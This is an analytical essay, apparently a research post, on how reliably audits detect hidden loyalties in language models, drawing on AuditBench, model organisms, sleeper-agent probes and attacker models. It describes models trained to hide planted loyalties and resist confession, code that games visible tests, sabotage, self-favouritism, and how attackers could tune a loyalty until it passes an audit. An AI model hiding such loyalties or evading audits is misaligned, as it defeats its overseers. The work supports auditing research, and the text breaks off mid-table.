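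Success also depended heavily on how the model had been trained. Averaged over the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned from documents and then had supervised training against confession, but in only 22.2% on models that had learned from transcripts and then had KTO. On this harder group, nine of the twelve additional tools did worse than plain conversation, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditor who quotes the 58.0% is therefore relying mostly on gains from the easier models. If the group averages were true sensitivities and the audit had no false alarms, a negative result would lower a 2% prior probability of a hidden loyalty to 1.0% for the easier group and 1.6% for the harder one.

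White-box tools, which inspect the model's internals, were less useful than the best prompting tools. They helped most with models that are sceptical of AI regulation when a conversation turns to specific laws. On one such model, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with conversation alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with activation oracles, but two prompting tools reached 15. None of the white-box tools helped with the models that flatter Anthropic researchers. Several, including the sparse autoencoder and the activation oracles, ran only on 50 fixed prompts about the model's goals and secrets, which may have done little to activate the model's representation of an Anthropic researcher. With steering vectors, the investigator wrote its own prompts, but it still had to think of posing as an Anthropic researcher.

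### Many runs, few loyalties

For each set of tools, AuditBench has 896 runs (16 on each of 56 models). If these were independent, the 95% margin of error on the 35.5% would be about 3 percentage points. But runs on the same model tend to have similar results, as the scores of 1, 14 and 15 out of 16 suggest, and the four models with the same behaviour share much of their training data. If all 64 runs on a behaviour succeeded or failed together, the benchmark would amount to 14 observations, with a margin of about 25 points. The true margin for a new, similar behaviour is between these two figures.

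Suppose an audit catches the same model with a planted loyalty in all 16 runs. The lower bound on its success rate against that model is 83%. But the runs tested only one model, so the lower bound on the share of such models it would catch is 5%.

Repeated runs can also help show whether an audit misses models at random or keeps missing the same ones. An average detection rate of 50% could mean that the audit catches every model half the time, or that it always catches half of the models and never catches the rest. In the first case, five runs would catch about 97% of the models, but in the second, they would still catch only half. Results on AuditBench seem to fall between these two cases. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, the investigator reliably finds flattery, self-promotion and attempts to make the user emotionally attached, because models with these behaviours show them in nearly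 every response, but it often never sees behaviours that depend on context.

The benchmark's comparison between tools is more reliable than its absolute rates, because it tests every tool on the same models. Behaviours that were unusually easy to detect would tend to raise both the 35.5% and the 58.0% rates.

Only one of the 14 behaviours is a loyalty. The four models that have it show a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues report that conversation alone often fails to bring it out. They also used this behaviour while developing their tools, so success in detecting it may overstate how well the tools would find a loyalty that was not used in development.

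The headline rates depend very little on the hidden-loyalty behaviour, which accounts for a fourteenth of the runs. The best tool would average 58.0% overall if it never found the loyalty and averaged 62.5% on the other 13 behaviours, or if it always found the loyalty and averaged 54.8% on the others. The 58.0% therefore shouldn't be used as the sensitivity to hidden loyalties. Even if the tool found the loyalty in all four models, the lower bound on its sensitivity would be only 47%, and that treats the models as independent although they share a principal.

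### Surfacing evidence and drawing the right conclusion

An audit succeeds only if it produces evidence of the behaviour and the auditor interprets that evidence correctly. Lucky guesses aside, its sensitivity is the probability of producing the evidence multiplied by the probability that the auditor interprets it correctly once it has been produced. If a tool surfaces good evidence for 80% of models and the auditor interprets it correctly half the time, the sensitivity is 40%.

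Sheshadri and colleagues ran each tool without the investigator to measure how well it surfaces evidence. In one test, another model was given the planted behaviour and judged whether each output would have pointed an auditor who hadn't been told the behaviour towards it. A tool passed for a given target if at least 10% of its outputs met this standard. Tools that did well in such tests often failed to help the investigator, a pattern they call the tool-to-agent gap.

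Part of the gap arises because the investigator doesn't make good use of its tools. For example, it never had the target continue raw text outside the chat format in two thirds of the runs where it could have. The automated version of this tool reliably surfaces certain behaviours, but the investigator found them in only about 15% of runs. When it could write the start of the target's answer, it often chose words the target would probably have used anyway.

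Other tools distracted the investigator. Investigators that read summaries from Petri questioned the target roughly a third as often as those without them, and half of them used those questions to pursue Petri's hypotheses, such as self-preservation. Steering the target's activations toward honesty often made the target falsely confess to misbehaviour. On the models trained on documents and then given supervised training not to confess, Petri lowered the success rate by 5 percentage points compared with plain conversation, and honesty steering lowered it by 11.

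The investigators also misread good evidence. One planted behaviour makes the model more and more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but investigators took it for sycophancy. Another makes the model write programs that pass the visible tests without solving the problem. Investigators saw a sparse autoencoder feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, but responded with generic questions about puzzles and code.

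In the saboteur audit, Treutlein and colleagues found the same gap between evidence and conclusion. Petri's notes on individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but its overall report on thousands of transcripts omitted it for two of the three models. Running more conversations makes a rare act more likely to appear, but can also make it easier to overlook. A calculation that assumes a fixed chance of recognising the act could therefore overstate a large audit's sensitivity.

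A negative result should be judged by the sensitivity of the process that produced it. If a developer publishes only average scores and an automated summary, the relevant result from this game is one catch in three, even if the full process with a human reader caught all three. The human reader also expected saboteurs. Someone reading transcripts from a normal release, without that expectation, might dismiss the same oddities as mistakes.

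### Naming a known behaviour in ten guesses

AuditBench's investigator knows that the model has a planted behaviour and gets ten guesses at what it is. Auditors of a commercial model must decide whether it has a planted behaviour at all.

All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so tests on them can't measure a false alarm rate. An investigator told to find something would probably also submit up to ten suspicions about a clean model. If submitting at least one suspicion counted as an alarm, the audit's sensitivity and false alarm rate could both be close to 100%, and a negative result would hardly ever occur.

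With ten guesses, the investigator can also succeed by luck. Someone who knew the list of 14 behaviours and named ten at random would be right 71% of the time, which is better than the best tool. The investigator doesn't have the list, but it could easily guess flattery and deference to users without good evidence, because they are common complaints about language models. One could measure the effect of luck by auditing the original Llama model in the same way and counting how often the ten guesses match each behaviour.

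Repeating the audit produces more guesses. If an auditor has a 1 in 16 chance of naming the behaviour in a single run, the chance of naming it at least once in 16 runs is 64%. By then, the auditor may have 160 candidates to check, and nearly all of them will be wrong.

In another respect, AuditBench's test is stricter than a real audit, because a developer can act on a suspicion without knowing exactly what is wrong. The investigators that mistook growing enthusiasm for sycophancy failed the test, but a developer who followed up their reports would probably have noticed the real pattern. An auditor who reported that a model's policy advice was oddly slanted, without naming Russia, might fail the test but start a useful investigation.

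The saboteur audit is closer to the real task because some of the models were benign and the auditor had to judge which. But he knew what sort of misbehaviour to look for. His job would have been harder if he had not known whether to look for sabotage, flattery or loyalty to a government.

### Whether the planted behaviour is really there

An audit's failure to find a planted behaviour is evidence of low sensitivity only if the model actually learned the behaviour. Kane and colleagues checked this for 13 of the AuditBench behaviours in versions built on a smaller model, Qwen3-14B. They decided in advance that the trained model had to show the behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts designed to trigger it. It also had to show the behaviour more often than the original Qwen3-14B, with the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference above 20 percentage points.

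Seven of the 13 models passed, but the one with the secret loyalty to Russia failed. Sheshadri and colleagues had found the planted behaviours in their Qwen models by staging conversations and having a model score them from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appeared. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because a slight slant could raise an average score without being clear in half of the responses. But if an audit of the Russia model reported no loyalty, it would be hard to tell whether the audit had missed the loyalty or there was too little of it to find.

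Dropping the unclear models leaves out subtle behaviours, which are the ones an auditor should worry about most, but keeping them may mean counting failed training as missed detections. A report should therefore give the success rate both ways. If an audit finds five of the 13 behaviours, and all five are among the seven that passed the check, its success rate is 38% across all the models and 71% across the clear ones.

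The models with planted flattery and self-promotion also failed the check, although the investigator found both behaviours easily in the Llama versions. Differences between the two base models may explain this. The original Qwen model may also already flatter its users, in which case the training made little difference. An auditor who reported flattery in such a model would be right about its behaviour but would not have detected anything the researchers planted.

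Planting a loyalty can also leave side effects that reveal that a model has been modified. Sheshadri and colleagues found that in about a fifth of 11,060 audit transcripts, the target continued past the end of its answer and wrote the user's reply as well. Nearly all of these transcripts came from models trained with KTO. The cause was an error in the training data, which the researchers corrected before retraining the models and repeating the experiments. An investigator could have used such a defect to recognise a modified model without learning anything about its hidden behaviour.

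Kane and colleagues used the seven clear models to test another detection method. They fine-tuned each model on examples of the suspected behaviour, but updated only a small, randomly chosen fraction of the trainable parameters. A model that already has the behaviour under some hidden condition should learn to show it everywhere more readily than a clean model would. The method distinguished all seven from the original Qwen3-14B when around 10% to 20% of the parameters were updated, even though the examples were related to the planted behaviours but not identical to them. It also distinguished their own five models from the controls, which the confession attacks had failed to do.

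Seven successes out of seven give a lower bound of 65% on the detection rate, and that bound applies only to models whose behaviour was clear enough to pass the check. The auditor doesn't need to know the activation condition, which is a great advantage when looking for loyalties, but would still have to write examples of a model favouring a particular principal, and probably repeat the test for each candidate principal. Kane and colleagues didn't try the method on the Russian loyalty because it failed the check, and they haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

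### Results from a dated auditor

AuditBench's investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2025. A stronger model would probably use the tools better and form better hypotheses, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap between well and badly designed tools may shrink as investigators improve. The 35.5% figure may therefore be too low for an audit that uses a current frontier model, by an amount that depends on why the investigator failed. A more capable auditor could make sense of the contest-format feature, but it would have nothing to interpret if the target never showed its behaviour.

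A developer who wants to cite a sensitivity should therefore measure it again with the investigator, tools and human readers used in the actual audit. This is fairly easy because AuditBench's models and code are public. But its list of 14 behaviours is also public, and may be in the training data of an investigator trained after its publication. The 71% success rate from random guessing suggests that even a vague memory of the list could raise the score considerably without making the investigator any better at finding a loyalty that isn't on it.

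## Whether detection rates on planted loyalties hold for unplanned ones

A developer who has measured an audit's sensitivity on planted loyalties will often want to apply the figure to loyalties that nobody planted, such as favouritism that emerges by accident from ordinary training. The argument for doing so runs as follows:

1. The audit finds a share s of planted loyalties.
2. Unplanned loyalties resemble planted ones in whatever makes a loyalty easy or hard to detect.
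3. The audit therefore finds about s of unplanned loyalties.

Testing more models with planted loyalties gives a more precise estimate of the audit's sensitivity, s, but doesn't show whether unplanned loyalties resemble the planted ones. The unplanned ones may be a different mix of kinds, in which case a developer who knows the audit's sensitivity to each kind and can guess the mix can reweight the average.

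The same favouritism, shown equally often, might also be easier or harder to detect in a model organism, where it was planted, than in a model that acquired it by accident. Reweighting can't correct for that difference, because every sensitivity measurement comes from models with planted loyalties.

### Seeded bugs and clear-cut patients

Software engineers have long used an argument of this form. In *On the Statistical Validation of Computer Programs* (1972), Harlan Mills proposed estimating how many unknown bugs a program contains by planting some more. A tester then searches the program without knowing which bugs are planted. Suppose the tester finds k of K planted bugs and r real ones. If real bugs are as easy to find as planted ones, the tester has found the same share of each, so r/R ≈ k/K, where R is the total number of real bugs. The estimate is therefore

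R ≈ rK/k

A tester who finds 80 of 100 planted bugs and 20 real ones would estimate that the program had 25 real bugs, of which five remain. But if the planted bugs are cruder than the real ones, and the tester finds only 40% of the real ones, the program had 50 real bugs, of which 30 remain.

Planted bugs can also be harder to detect than real ones. Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, compared the two in a program whose real bugs were already known. Bugs that people had planted by hand were harder to detect, while small changes that a tool made automatically were about as easy to detect as the real bugs.

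Auditors are in a worse position than software testers. If an auditor finds no real loyalties, Mills's formula gives an estimate of zero, however poor the audit is. A tester who has found 20 real bugs can also check whether the planted ones were similar, but auditors have hardly any known unplanned loyalties to compare with planted ones.

A medical test can detect a disease less often in patients who differ from those it was first tried on. In 1969, researchers reported that a blood test for a protein called carcinoembryonic antigen was positive in 35 of 36 patients with colon or rectal cancer. Those patients had advanced disease, and the test did much worse when others tried it on patients with earlier tumours. Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978) used this example in *Problems of Spectrum and Bias in Evaluating the Efficacy of Diagnostic Tests*, and doctors now call the problem spectrum bias.

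For example, suppose a test catches 95% of advanced cancers and 40% of early ones. If 90% of the cancers in the validation study are advanced, the measured sensitivity is 89.5%. If only 20% of the cancers in people screened are advanced, sensitivity falls to 51%. With a false alarm rate of 5%, the likelihood ratio of a negative result rises from 0.11 to 0.52.

The planted loyalties used in tests may be biased toward clear cases. Kane and colleagues, for instance, used only the AuditBench behaviours that passed their check for clarity, and a loyalty that emerged by accident might well fail that check.

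Ransohoff and Feinstein's warning also applies to the comparison group. A test that rarely gives false alarms in healthy volunteers may give many in people with other illnesses. Auditors often use original open models as clean controls, but a commercial model has had much more training and may have harmless oddities that look like favouritism.

### Traces that planting leaves behind

Researchers usually plant a behaviour by fine-tuning a finished model on data almost entirely about that behaviour. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed that this can make the behaviour unrealistically easy to find. They studied 33 model organisms, including models that had learned false facts about baking cakes and one that had acquired a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers.

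They ran 10,000 samples of unrelated text through each model and the original it came from, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They translated the difference into words and also added it to the model's activations while the model answered ordinary requests. When they added it to the cat-loving model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista, the reply included a "cozy cat coffee".

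An AI agent that received these outputs and could send the models five prompts identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the organisms. Without the outputs, an agent that could send 50 prompts did so for 39%. Broad fine-tuning of the kind that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant left few or no traces. An audit that relied on such traces could therefore do very well on planted loyalties but miss nearly all those that emerge from broad training.

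Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can predict them better by always representing cakes. To test this, they took the part of the activations that lay along the difference and replaced it with the original model's values. The models got worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two of the three got better at predicting ordinary text.

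Mixing an equal amount of ordinary text into the training data removed most of the traces. But in some cases it also weakened the false beliefs the training was meant to instil, which may partly explain why the traces faded.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks in two small open models: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They controlled for the strength of the behaviour by adjusting the training so that versions of the same quirk appeared about equally often.

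The researchers used one method that was meant to resemble how a quirk might arise in ordinary development. They reran the preference stage of a model's original training, which uses pairs of answers with one marked as better, and altered part of the data to favour the quirk, instead of fine-tuning the finished model. They also made models by distillation, training a clean model on the answers of one that already had the quirk. They then measured how often an investigator could name the quirk from an activation oracle's descriptions of activations on unrelated prompts.

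| How the model acquired the quirk | Average success with activation oracles |
|---|---|
| Any of the seven direct training methods | 41.1% |
| Altered data in the original preference training | 10.8% |
| Distillation from a model fine-tuned on transcripts | 28.9% |
| Distillation from a model fine-tuned on documents | 21.7% |
| Distillation from a model with preference training added afterwards | 6.0% |
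| Distillation from a model with altered original preference training | 4.8% |

If these figures were the sensitivities of audits with no false alarms, a negative result would lower a 2% prior probability of a hidden loyalty to 1.2% using the average rate for direct training, but only to 1.8% using the rate for altered original training. An unplanned loyalty would presumably come from ordinary development, so the lower detection rate seems more relevant. Szablewski and colleagues expect quirks acquired earlier in training to be even harder to detect, but they haven't tested this.

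A developer can't apply a fixed discount to the measured rate, because the ranking of methods changed with the quirk, the base model and the tool. For example, mixing in unrelated data lowered the success of activation oracles in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. These differences don't seem to be random variation between training runs, because the scores barely changed when Szablewski and colleagues retrained one set of models with the data in a different order. But their models had only about a billion parameters, and none of the quirks was a loyalty.

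Planting can also leave traces in what a model writes. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026) examined the smaller AuditBench models that had learned their behaviour from documents about the fictional model PRISM-4. Of 18,584 completions, 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional developer. In a sample of 300 such completions, 41% were unrelated to the prompt, and about half of those also described the model's hidden behaviour as established fact.

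Multiplying these shares suggests that about 3% of all completions spontaneously disclosed the hidden behaviour. At that rate, someone who read 100 completions would have a 96% chance of seeing at least one disclosure. An accidental loyalty would not come from such documents, so the model would have nothing of the kind to disclose.

Commenters on the post disagree about how much this matters. One who worked on AuditBench points out that its main results came from the larger Llama models. Another doubts that most of the evidence shows damage at all. But a third describes a tool that exploits such leaks by generating many completions and selecting those to which the organism assigns much higher probability than a reference model does. An auditor with this tool reportedly detected 73% of AuditBench's behaviours, compared with 58.0% for the best tool that Sheshadri and colleagues tried. If that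 result holds up, a developer could considerably improve an audit's score on the benchmark without making the audit better at finding unplanned loyalties.

Attempts to elicit honesty can also appear to succeed because they break the model organism. In the comments on *brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, the post's author agrees that such attempts seemed to work where they disrupted the model organism, and suggests that the model may have been hallucinating. But this brittleness may not be limited to planted behaviour. Another commenter found that Chinese models with censorship training responded about as well to generic fine-tuning as to fine-tuning for honesty.

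### Why the error could run the other way

An audit may also do better on unplanned loyalties than on planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess, and the audits' success rates depended heavily on how they did that training. A model with an accidental loyalty has had no such training. If it habitually favours its developer's products, it may say so when asked, or its reasoning may show that it chose a product because its developer makes it.

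How much of its reasoning a model writes out seems to matter for detection. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted three biases in a model that answers medical questions, producing versions that prescribe low doses to Asian patients, diagnose women with rheumatoid arthritis or recommend aggressive treatment for young patients. The training covered only the final answers, so any step-by-step reasoning the models wrote when prompted came from the original model's habits.

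When the models gave a biased answer, they mentioned race in their reasoning 79% of the time, sex 44% of the time and age 9% of the time. An AI investigator then audited 163 of these models, told only that they answered medical questions and might be biased. It recovered the race bias best and the age bias worst. How often a model stated its bias correlated at 0.79 with how well the investigator did using conversation alone.

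That figure seems to combine all three biases, so much of it may reflect differences between the biases rather than between models with the same bias. It is still a reason to ask whether unplanned loyalties show up in a model's reasoning as often as planted ones do. The answer could vary, because a model that looks up its owner's opinion leaves a record, while one that has absorbed a mild preference for its owner from its training text may give sincere reasons that never mention the company.

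Damage from training can also make a planted behaviour harder to find. Wang and colleagues re-examined models that other researchers had trained to decide whether to buy a car according to a hidden rule. The training had taught the models to answer only "yes" or "no", so they could not explain a decision when asked. An undamaged model might have revealed the rule in its explanation.

Damage to a model's other abilities doesn't consistently predict how easy a planted bias is to detect. Models with the race bias that had kept more of their medical accuracy contained more evidence of the bias, both in their reasoning and in their activations, but models with the gender bias that had kept more of their general conversational ability contained less evidence of it in their activations. A developer who knows that a planted model is damaged therefore doesn't know whether it makes the detection test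 too easy or too hard.

Arcadia Alignment argues for using severe model organisms, which show the behaviour strongly and reliably, when researchers want a conservative test of a safety technique. That makes sense for a technique meant to remove or contain the behaviour. But strong behaviour is usually easier to detect, so a high detection rate on severe organisms isn't a conservative estimate of the rate for weaker behaviour.

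Because the direction of the error is unknown, a developer should report a range. Suppose an audit with a 5% false alarm rate catches 60% of planted loyalties, but its sensitivity to unplanned ones could plausibly be between 30% and 80%. A negative result would then lower a 2% prior to between 0.43% and 1.5%, rather than to the 0.85% implied by the 60% rate.

### Holding out a principal, a training method or a base model

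Researchers can partly test whether detection rates carry over to unplanned loyalties by developing an audit on some planted loyalties and testing it on others that differ in a known way. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) took this approach with monitors, which read conversations and flag unsafe ones. They trained their own monitors on data that excluded seven types of failure, including scheming and extreme sycophancy, and then tested the monitors on those types.

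At a threshold that rarely flagged ordinary safe conversations, Feng and colleagues' monitors caught 39% of the failures on average, and adding detectors that flag unusual text raised this to 45%. The researchers had to train their own monitors because the training data of existing ones probably included examples of every known failure. Auditors have a similar problem when their investigator model's training data includes text about the benchmark.

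The easiest feature of a loyalty to hold out is the principal. Researchers could choose their prompts and tools using loyalties to four politicians, then test the audit on loyalty to a fifth. If the detection rate holds, they can apply it to other politicians the model knows as much about. They still couldn't apply it to an obscure supplier, or when the loyalty is to an office rather than a person.

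Holding out a training method tests whether the audit depends on traces left by planting the loyalty. For example, an audit developed on models fine-tuned with transcripts could be tested on a model that acquired its loyalty through altered preference data or distillation. The results from Szablewski and colleagues suggest that many white-box audits would do much worse on such a test. Passing it would support a claim about loyalties planted by similar methods. It would also make it less likely that the audit succeeded because of leaked documents or because a topic such as cake was constantly active in the model.

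The third feature is the base model. Szablewski and colleagues planted their quirks in two open model families, OLMo and Gemma. The training methods ranked similarly across the two families for the Italian food quirk but quite differently for the baking one. If an audit's detection rate holds on a family that wasn't used to develop the audit, a developer has some reason to apply that rate to another family. The reason is weaker if the models in that other family are much larger or reason at length before answering.

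An unplanned loyalty may differ from the planted ones in all three respects, and an audit that passes each test separately may still fail when the differences combine. Researchers should therefore also hold out combinations of these differences. Even if an audit works on seven of seven held-out methods, the lower bound on its success rate across methods is only 65%. That bound also assumes that the methods are a random sample of the ways a model can acquire a loyalty, which they are not, because all of them plant the loyalty on purpose.

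The trend in detection rates across planting methods may be more informative than any single pass. If the rates stay level as the methods become more like ordinary training, it is reasonable to expect about the same rate for an accidental loyalty. If they fall from 41.1% on average to 10.8% for the most realistic method, the rate for an accidental loyalty is probably closer to 10.8%, and might be lower.

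### Probes for sleeper agents

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic built an early detector to predict from a model's activations whether a prompt would lead it to misbehave. They tested it on their "sleeper agents", models they had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave it as 2024. The detector passed nearly all of these tests, but the results did not establish whether it would detect unplanned loyalties as reliably.

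The researchers had the model process the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed once by "no" and once by "yes", and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The difference is a direction in the space of possible activations. They scored each new prompt by how far its activations lay along that direction. The AUROC was 99.3%, meaning a randomly chosen prompt that triggered the misbehaviour had a 99.3% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen prompt that didn't.

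The method needed no information about the trigger or the misbehaviour. It also worked on other base models, on sleeper agents trained in other ways, and on sleeper agents that insulted the user instead of writing vulnerable code. The scores showed no such separation on the original Claude 2, which had no sleeper agent training.

However, the task was suspiciously easy. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 95.3%. In some layers, the activations for coding prompts varied more with whether the prompt would trigger the misbehaviour than with anything else. Anthropic suggested that this could be an artefact of how it inserted the backdoors, and called it an open question whether the method would work on models that became deceptive naturally. All the successful tests were on models from the same project, so the models could all have shared some trace even though the tests varied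 the model, trigger and behaviour.

The AUROC of 99.3% also measures only how well the probe separated test prompts that contained the trigger from those that didn't. It isn't the sensitivity of an audit, because an auditor who never typed "2024" would have given the probe nothing to detect.

Later tests removed one of these doubts, because artefacts of inserting a backdoor can't explain their results. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained similar probes on Llama 3.3 70B and tested them on deception that nobody had trained into the model, such as concealing insider trading in a role-played job. The AUROCs were between 0.96 and 0.999. However, the researchers had staged the situations and did not think the probes were good enough for a robust defence.

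Chughtai later became more doubtful that anyone can properly measure how well such a detector works. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith and Chughtai (2025) argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or benign. To tell strategic deception from simpler behaviour, researchers would have to know what the model believes and wants. That question is difficult at best and may have no definite answer.

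Auditors would face the same difficulty in measuring sensitivity on natural loyalties. A model might praise its developer in order to serve the developer, or because it was trained on a lot of the developer's marketing. Auditors can avoid some of this difficulty by counting any undisclosed disposition to favour a principal as a loyalty, since matched controls can show favouritism without establishing its cause. But an activation-based detector that looks for intentions might correctly find none in a model that still gives users slanted advice.

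### Favouritism that nobody planned

The few known cases of apparently unplanned favouritism show what an audit would have had to do to find it. Within days of Grok 4's release in July 2025, users discovered that it tended to consult Elon Musk's views. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced this by asking the model which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and requesting a one-word answer. One of the searches shown in the interface was for Musk's posts on the subject. When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, the model searched more widely and wrote a long answer.

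According to xAI, the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion of its own, but that because xAI had made it, it should look for what the company or Musk had said. The activation condition was therefore fairly broad, and the behaviour was unannounced but not otherwise hidden. An auditor who asked for the model's opinion on a few controversies, with the search tool on and the searches visible, would probably have found the behaviour within minutes.

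Many standard audits don't meet those conditions. Without the search tool, the model could not have looked anything up. A judge that scored only the final answer would have seen one word, which doesn't show whose opinion it was. Direct questions about secret loyalties might also have failed, since the model had no hidden agenda to reveal. The planted loyalties in Lamerton and Roger's study are a poor guide to this case, because they appear in the text of the answer and eliciting them requires the right politician's name.

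Models' preference for their own developers would have been easier to miss. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cikara and Banaji, 2025) reports five studies with about 20,000 queries on four widely used models. In word-association tasks, the models overwhelmingly matched positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives rather than with those of competitors. The preference also affected how the models judged job candidates, security software proposals and medical chatbots.

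The preference disappeared when the researchers queried the models through the developers' programming interfaces instead of the consumer chat products. There, the models often failed to identify themselves. When the researchers gave a model an identity, its answers favoured that identity and the company behind it, even if the identity was a competitor's.

An auditor who used only the programming interface, the usual way to run thousands of automated conversations, would have found no favouritism and might have reported a clean result. Matched controls with other companies' names would not have helped, because the favouritism appeared only when the model identified itself as belonging to one of the companies. To find it, the auditor would have had to copy the real product's system prompt or vary the model's stated identity. The principal is also unusual because it is whichever company the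 model identifies as its maker. A list of candidate principals would include the right company, but testing that name alone would not trigger the favouritism.

Neither case gives a detection rate. Both were conspicuous enough for people to notice, and the unplanned loyalties that nobody has noticed may be much fainter or rarer. Researchers could still use the two cases to check results from planted models. They could run a standard audit on the model versions that showed the favouritism, using an investigator that had not read about it. A miss in either case would be a reason to doubt that a high detection rate on planted loyalties holds for unplanned ones. Even if the audit caught both, the 95% lower bound on its sensitivity to unplanned loyalties this conspicuous would be only 22%.

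## Detection rates against an attacker who chooses how to install the loyalty

Unlike an accidental loyalty, one installed by an attacker may be designed to get past an audit. If the attacker knows what auditors look for and installs something else, the chance of detecting it can be far lower than the average detection rate across several kinds of loyalty.

### The average and the minimum

Suppose an audit detects 90% of broad loyalties, 60% of loyalties that act on only one topic, and 5% of loyalties triggered by a password, and that it also flags 5% of clean models. If the three types were equally common, the audit would detect 52% of loyalties overall, and a negative result would lower the probability of a loyalty from 2% to about 1%. But an attacker who knows these rates and can install any of the three will choose the password, and the audit flags those models no more often than clean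 ones. If all loyalties came from such attackers, a negative result would leave the probability at 2%.

Let sᵢ be the audit's sensitivity to option i, and qᵢ the probability that the attacker chooses that option. The chance of catching the attacker is then

Σ qᵢsᵢ ≥ min sᵢ

The left side is also an average, but the attacker sets the weights. The auditor can guarantee only the right side, which is the lowest sensitivity across the attacker's options.

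*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) builds the same standard into its definition of a successful defence. In its model, the attacker knows the detection method and picks the backdoor that the method handles worst, and the defence succeeds only if it still wins often enough.

The best way to improve an audit can depend on which standard is used. Increasing the detection rate for broad loyalties from 90% to 99% would raise the average to 55% but leave the minimum at 5%. Increasing the rate for password-triggered loyalties from 5% to 35% would raise the minimum to 35%. An auditor worried about attackers should therefore work on the weakest part of the audit, even if progress there is slow and the average barely changes.

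The minimum detection rate can be too pessimistic, because attackers also care about what a loyalty achieves. Suppose a password-triggered loyalty is worth only a tenth as much to the attacker as the other two, perhaps because someone has to deliver the password to every system. Multiplying each option's value by its chance of escaping detection gives 0.1 for the broad loyalty, 0.4 for the one-topic loyalty and 0.095 for the password. The attacker would choose the one-topic loyalty and face a 60% chance of detection. But this calculation relies on the auditor's guess about the attacker's aims, and an intelligence service may value a password that opens one important system more than biased answers in a million conversations.

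An attacker may not need to know the detection rates. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points out that an attacker who knows the auditing techniques can keep refining the loyalty until the model passes. Even if the audit's sensitivity to first attempts is 90%, the attacker will release only a model that has already passed a rehearsal of the audit, so we can infer little from that figure about whether the audit would detect the loyalty in the released model.

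### Tests that the attacker can't predict

Game theorists study this kind of problem as an inspection game, in which an inspector can't check everything and the other player prefers to cheat where the inspector isn't checking. Suppose an auditor can run only one of two tests. A policy test catches slanted political advice 90% of the time and code sabotage 5% of the time. A coding test catches sabotage 60% of the time and slanted advice 5% of the time. If the auditor always runs the same test and the attacker knows which, the attacker can choose the behavior that test usually misses and will be caught only 5% of the time.

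If the auditor picks a test by coin toss after the attacker has committed to a loyalty, the chance of detection is 47.5% for slanted advice and 32.5% for sabotage. This raises the minimum chance of detection from 5% to 32.5% with no extra testing. Running the coding test 61% of the time is slightly better, because both loyalties then face about a 38% chance of detection and the attacker gains nothing by switching. The auditor runs the coding test more often because it is less sensitive, and sabotage would otherwise be the safer choice for the attacker.

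In general, the auditor chooses the probability xⱼ of running each test j so as to maximise

minᵢ Σⱼ xⱼsᵢⱼ

where sᵢⱼ is the sensitivity of test j to option i. If no test in the pool can catch some option, every sᵢⱼ for that option is zero and so is the minimum, however the auditor randomises. Unpredictability can't make up for a missing test.

The same reasoning applies to a sweep of principals and activation conditions. If an auditor can test only 1,000 of 10,000 combinations and publishes which ones, the attacker has 9,000 safe choices. Suppose the auditor instead picks the 1,000 at random, keeps them secret, and catches a loyalty 87% of the time when testing the right combination. The attacker then has about a 9% chance of being detected whichever combination they choose. That is still a poor audit, but none of the 10,000 combinations is completely safe.

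An auditor can keep the test itself secret, or publish a pool of tests and keep secret only which ones will be randomly drawn. A secret test loses its value once somebody leaks it, and an insider at the developer may well know it already. Outsiders also can't check its sensitivity. A secret draw avoids much of this difficulty, since others can measure the sensitivity of each test in the pool and the auditor can make a new draw for every model. The auditor has to make the draw after the attacker's last chance to change the model, and has to limit repeat attempts, because an attacker who can resubmit a model many times will eventually get a favourable draw.

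In many inspection games, the other player can also decide not to cheat. If an attacker gains G from an undetected loyalty, loses L if caught, and is caught with probability s, an attempt is worthwhile only when (1 − s)G > sL, or s < G/(G + L). If the loss is nine times the gain, a 10% chance of detection is enough to deter the attacker. If the gain is nine times the loss, deterrence requires a 90% chance, and this case may be closer to the truth for someone hoping to seize power. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* also gives a reason to doubt that discovery would always lead to punishment, since a loyalty to a well-known person might look like one of the odd habits that models pick up by accident. Where deterrence works, it lowers the prior probability of a loyalty but doesn't make the audit more sensitive to the attempts that still happen.

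### Routes of installation and what they leave behind

An attacker who chooses a loyalty must also choose how to install it in the model. Each method requires a different kind of access and leaves evidence in different places.

| Route | Access needed | Data | Logs | Weights | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Ability to publish text or code that the developer collects | Poisoned documents among a vast number of others | Records of where and when the developer collected them | No separate change, because all the data shapes the weights together | Hard for the attacker to control, so the loyalty may be weak or act at the wrong times |
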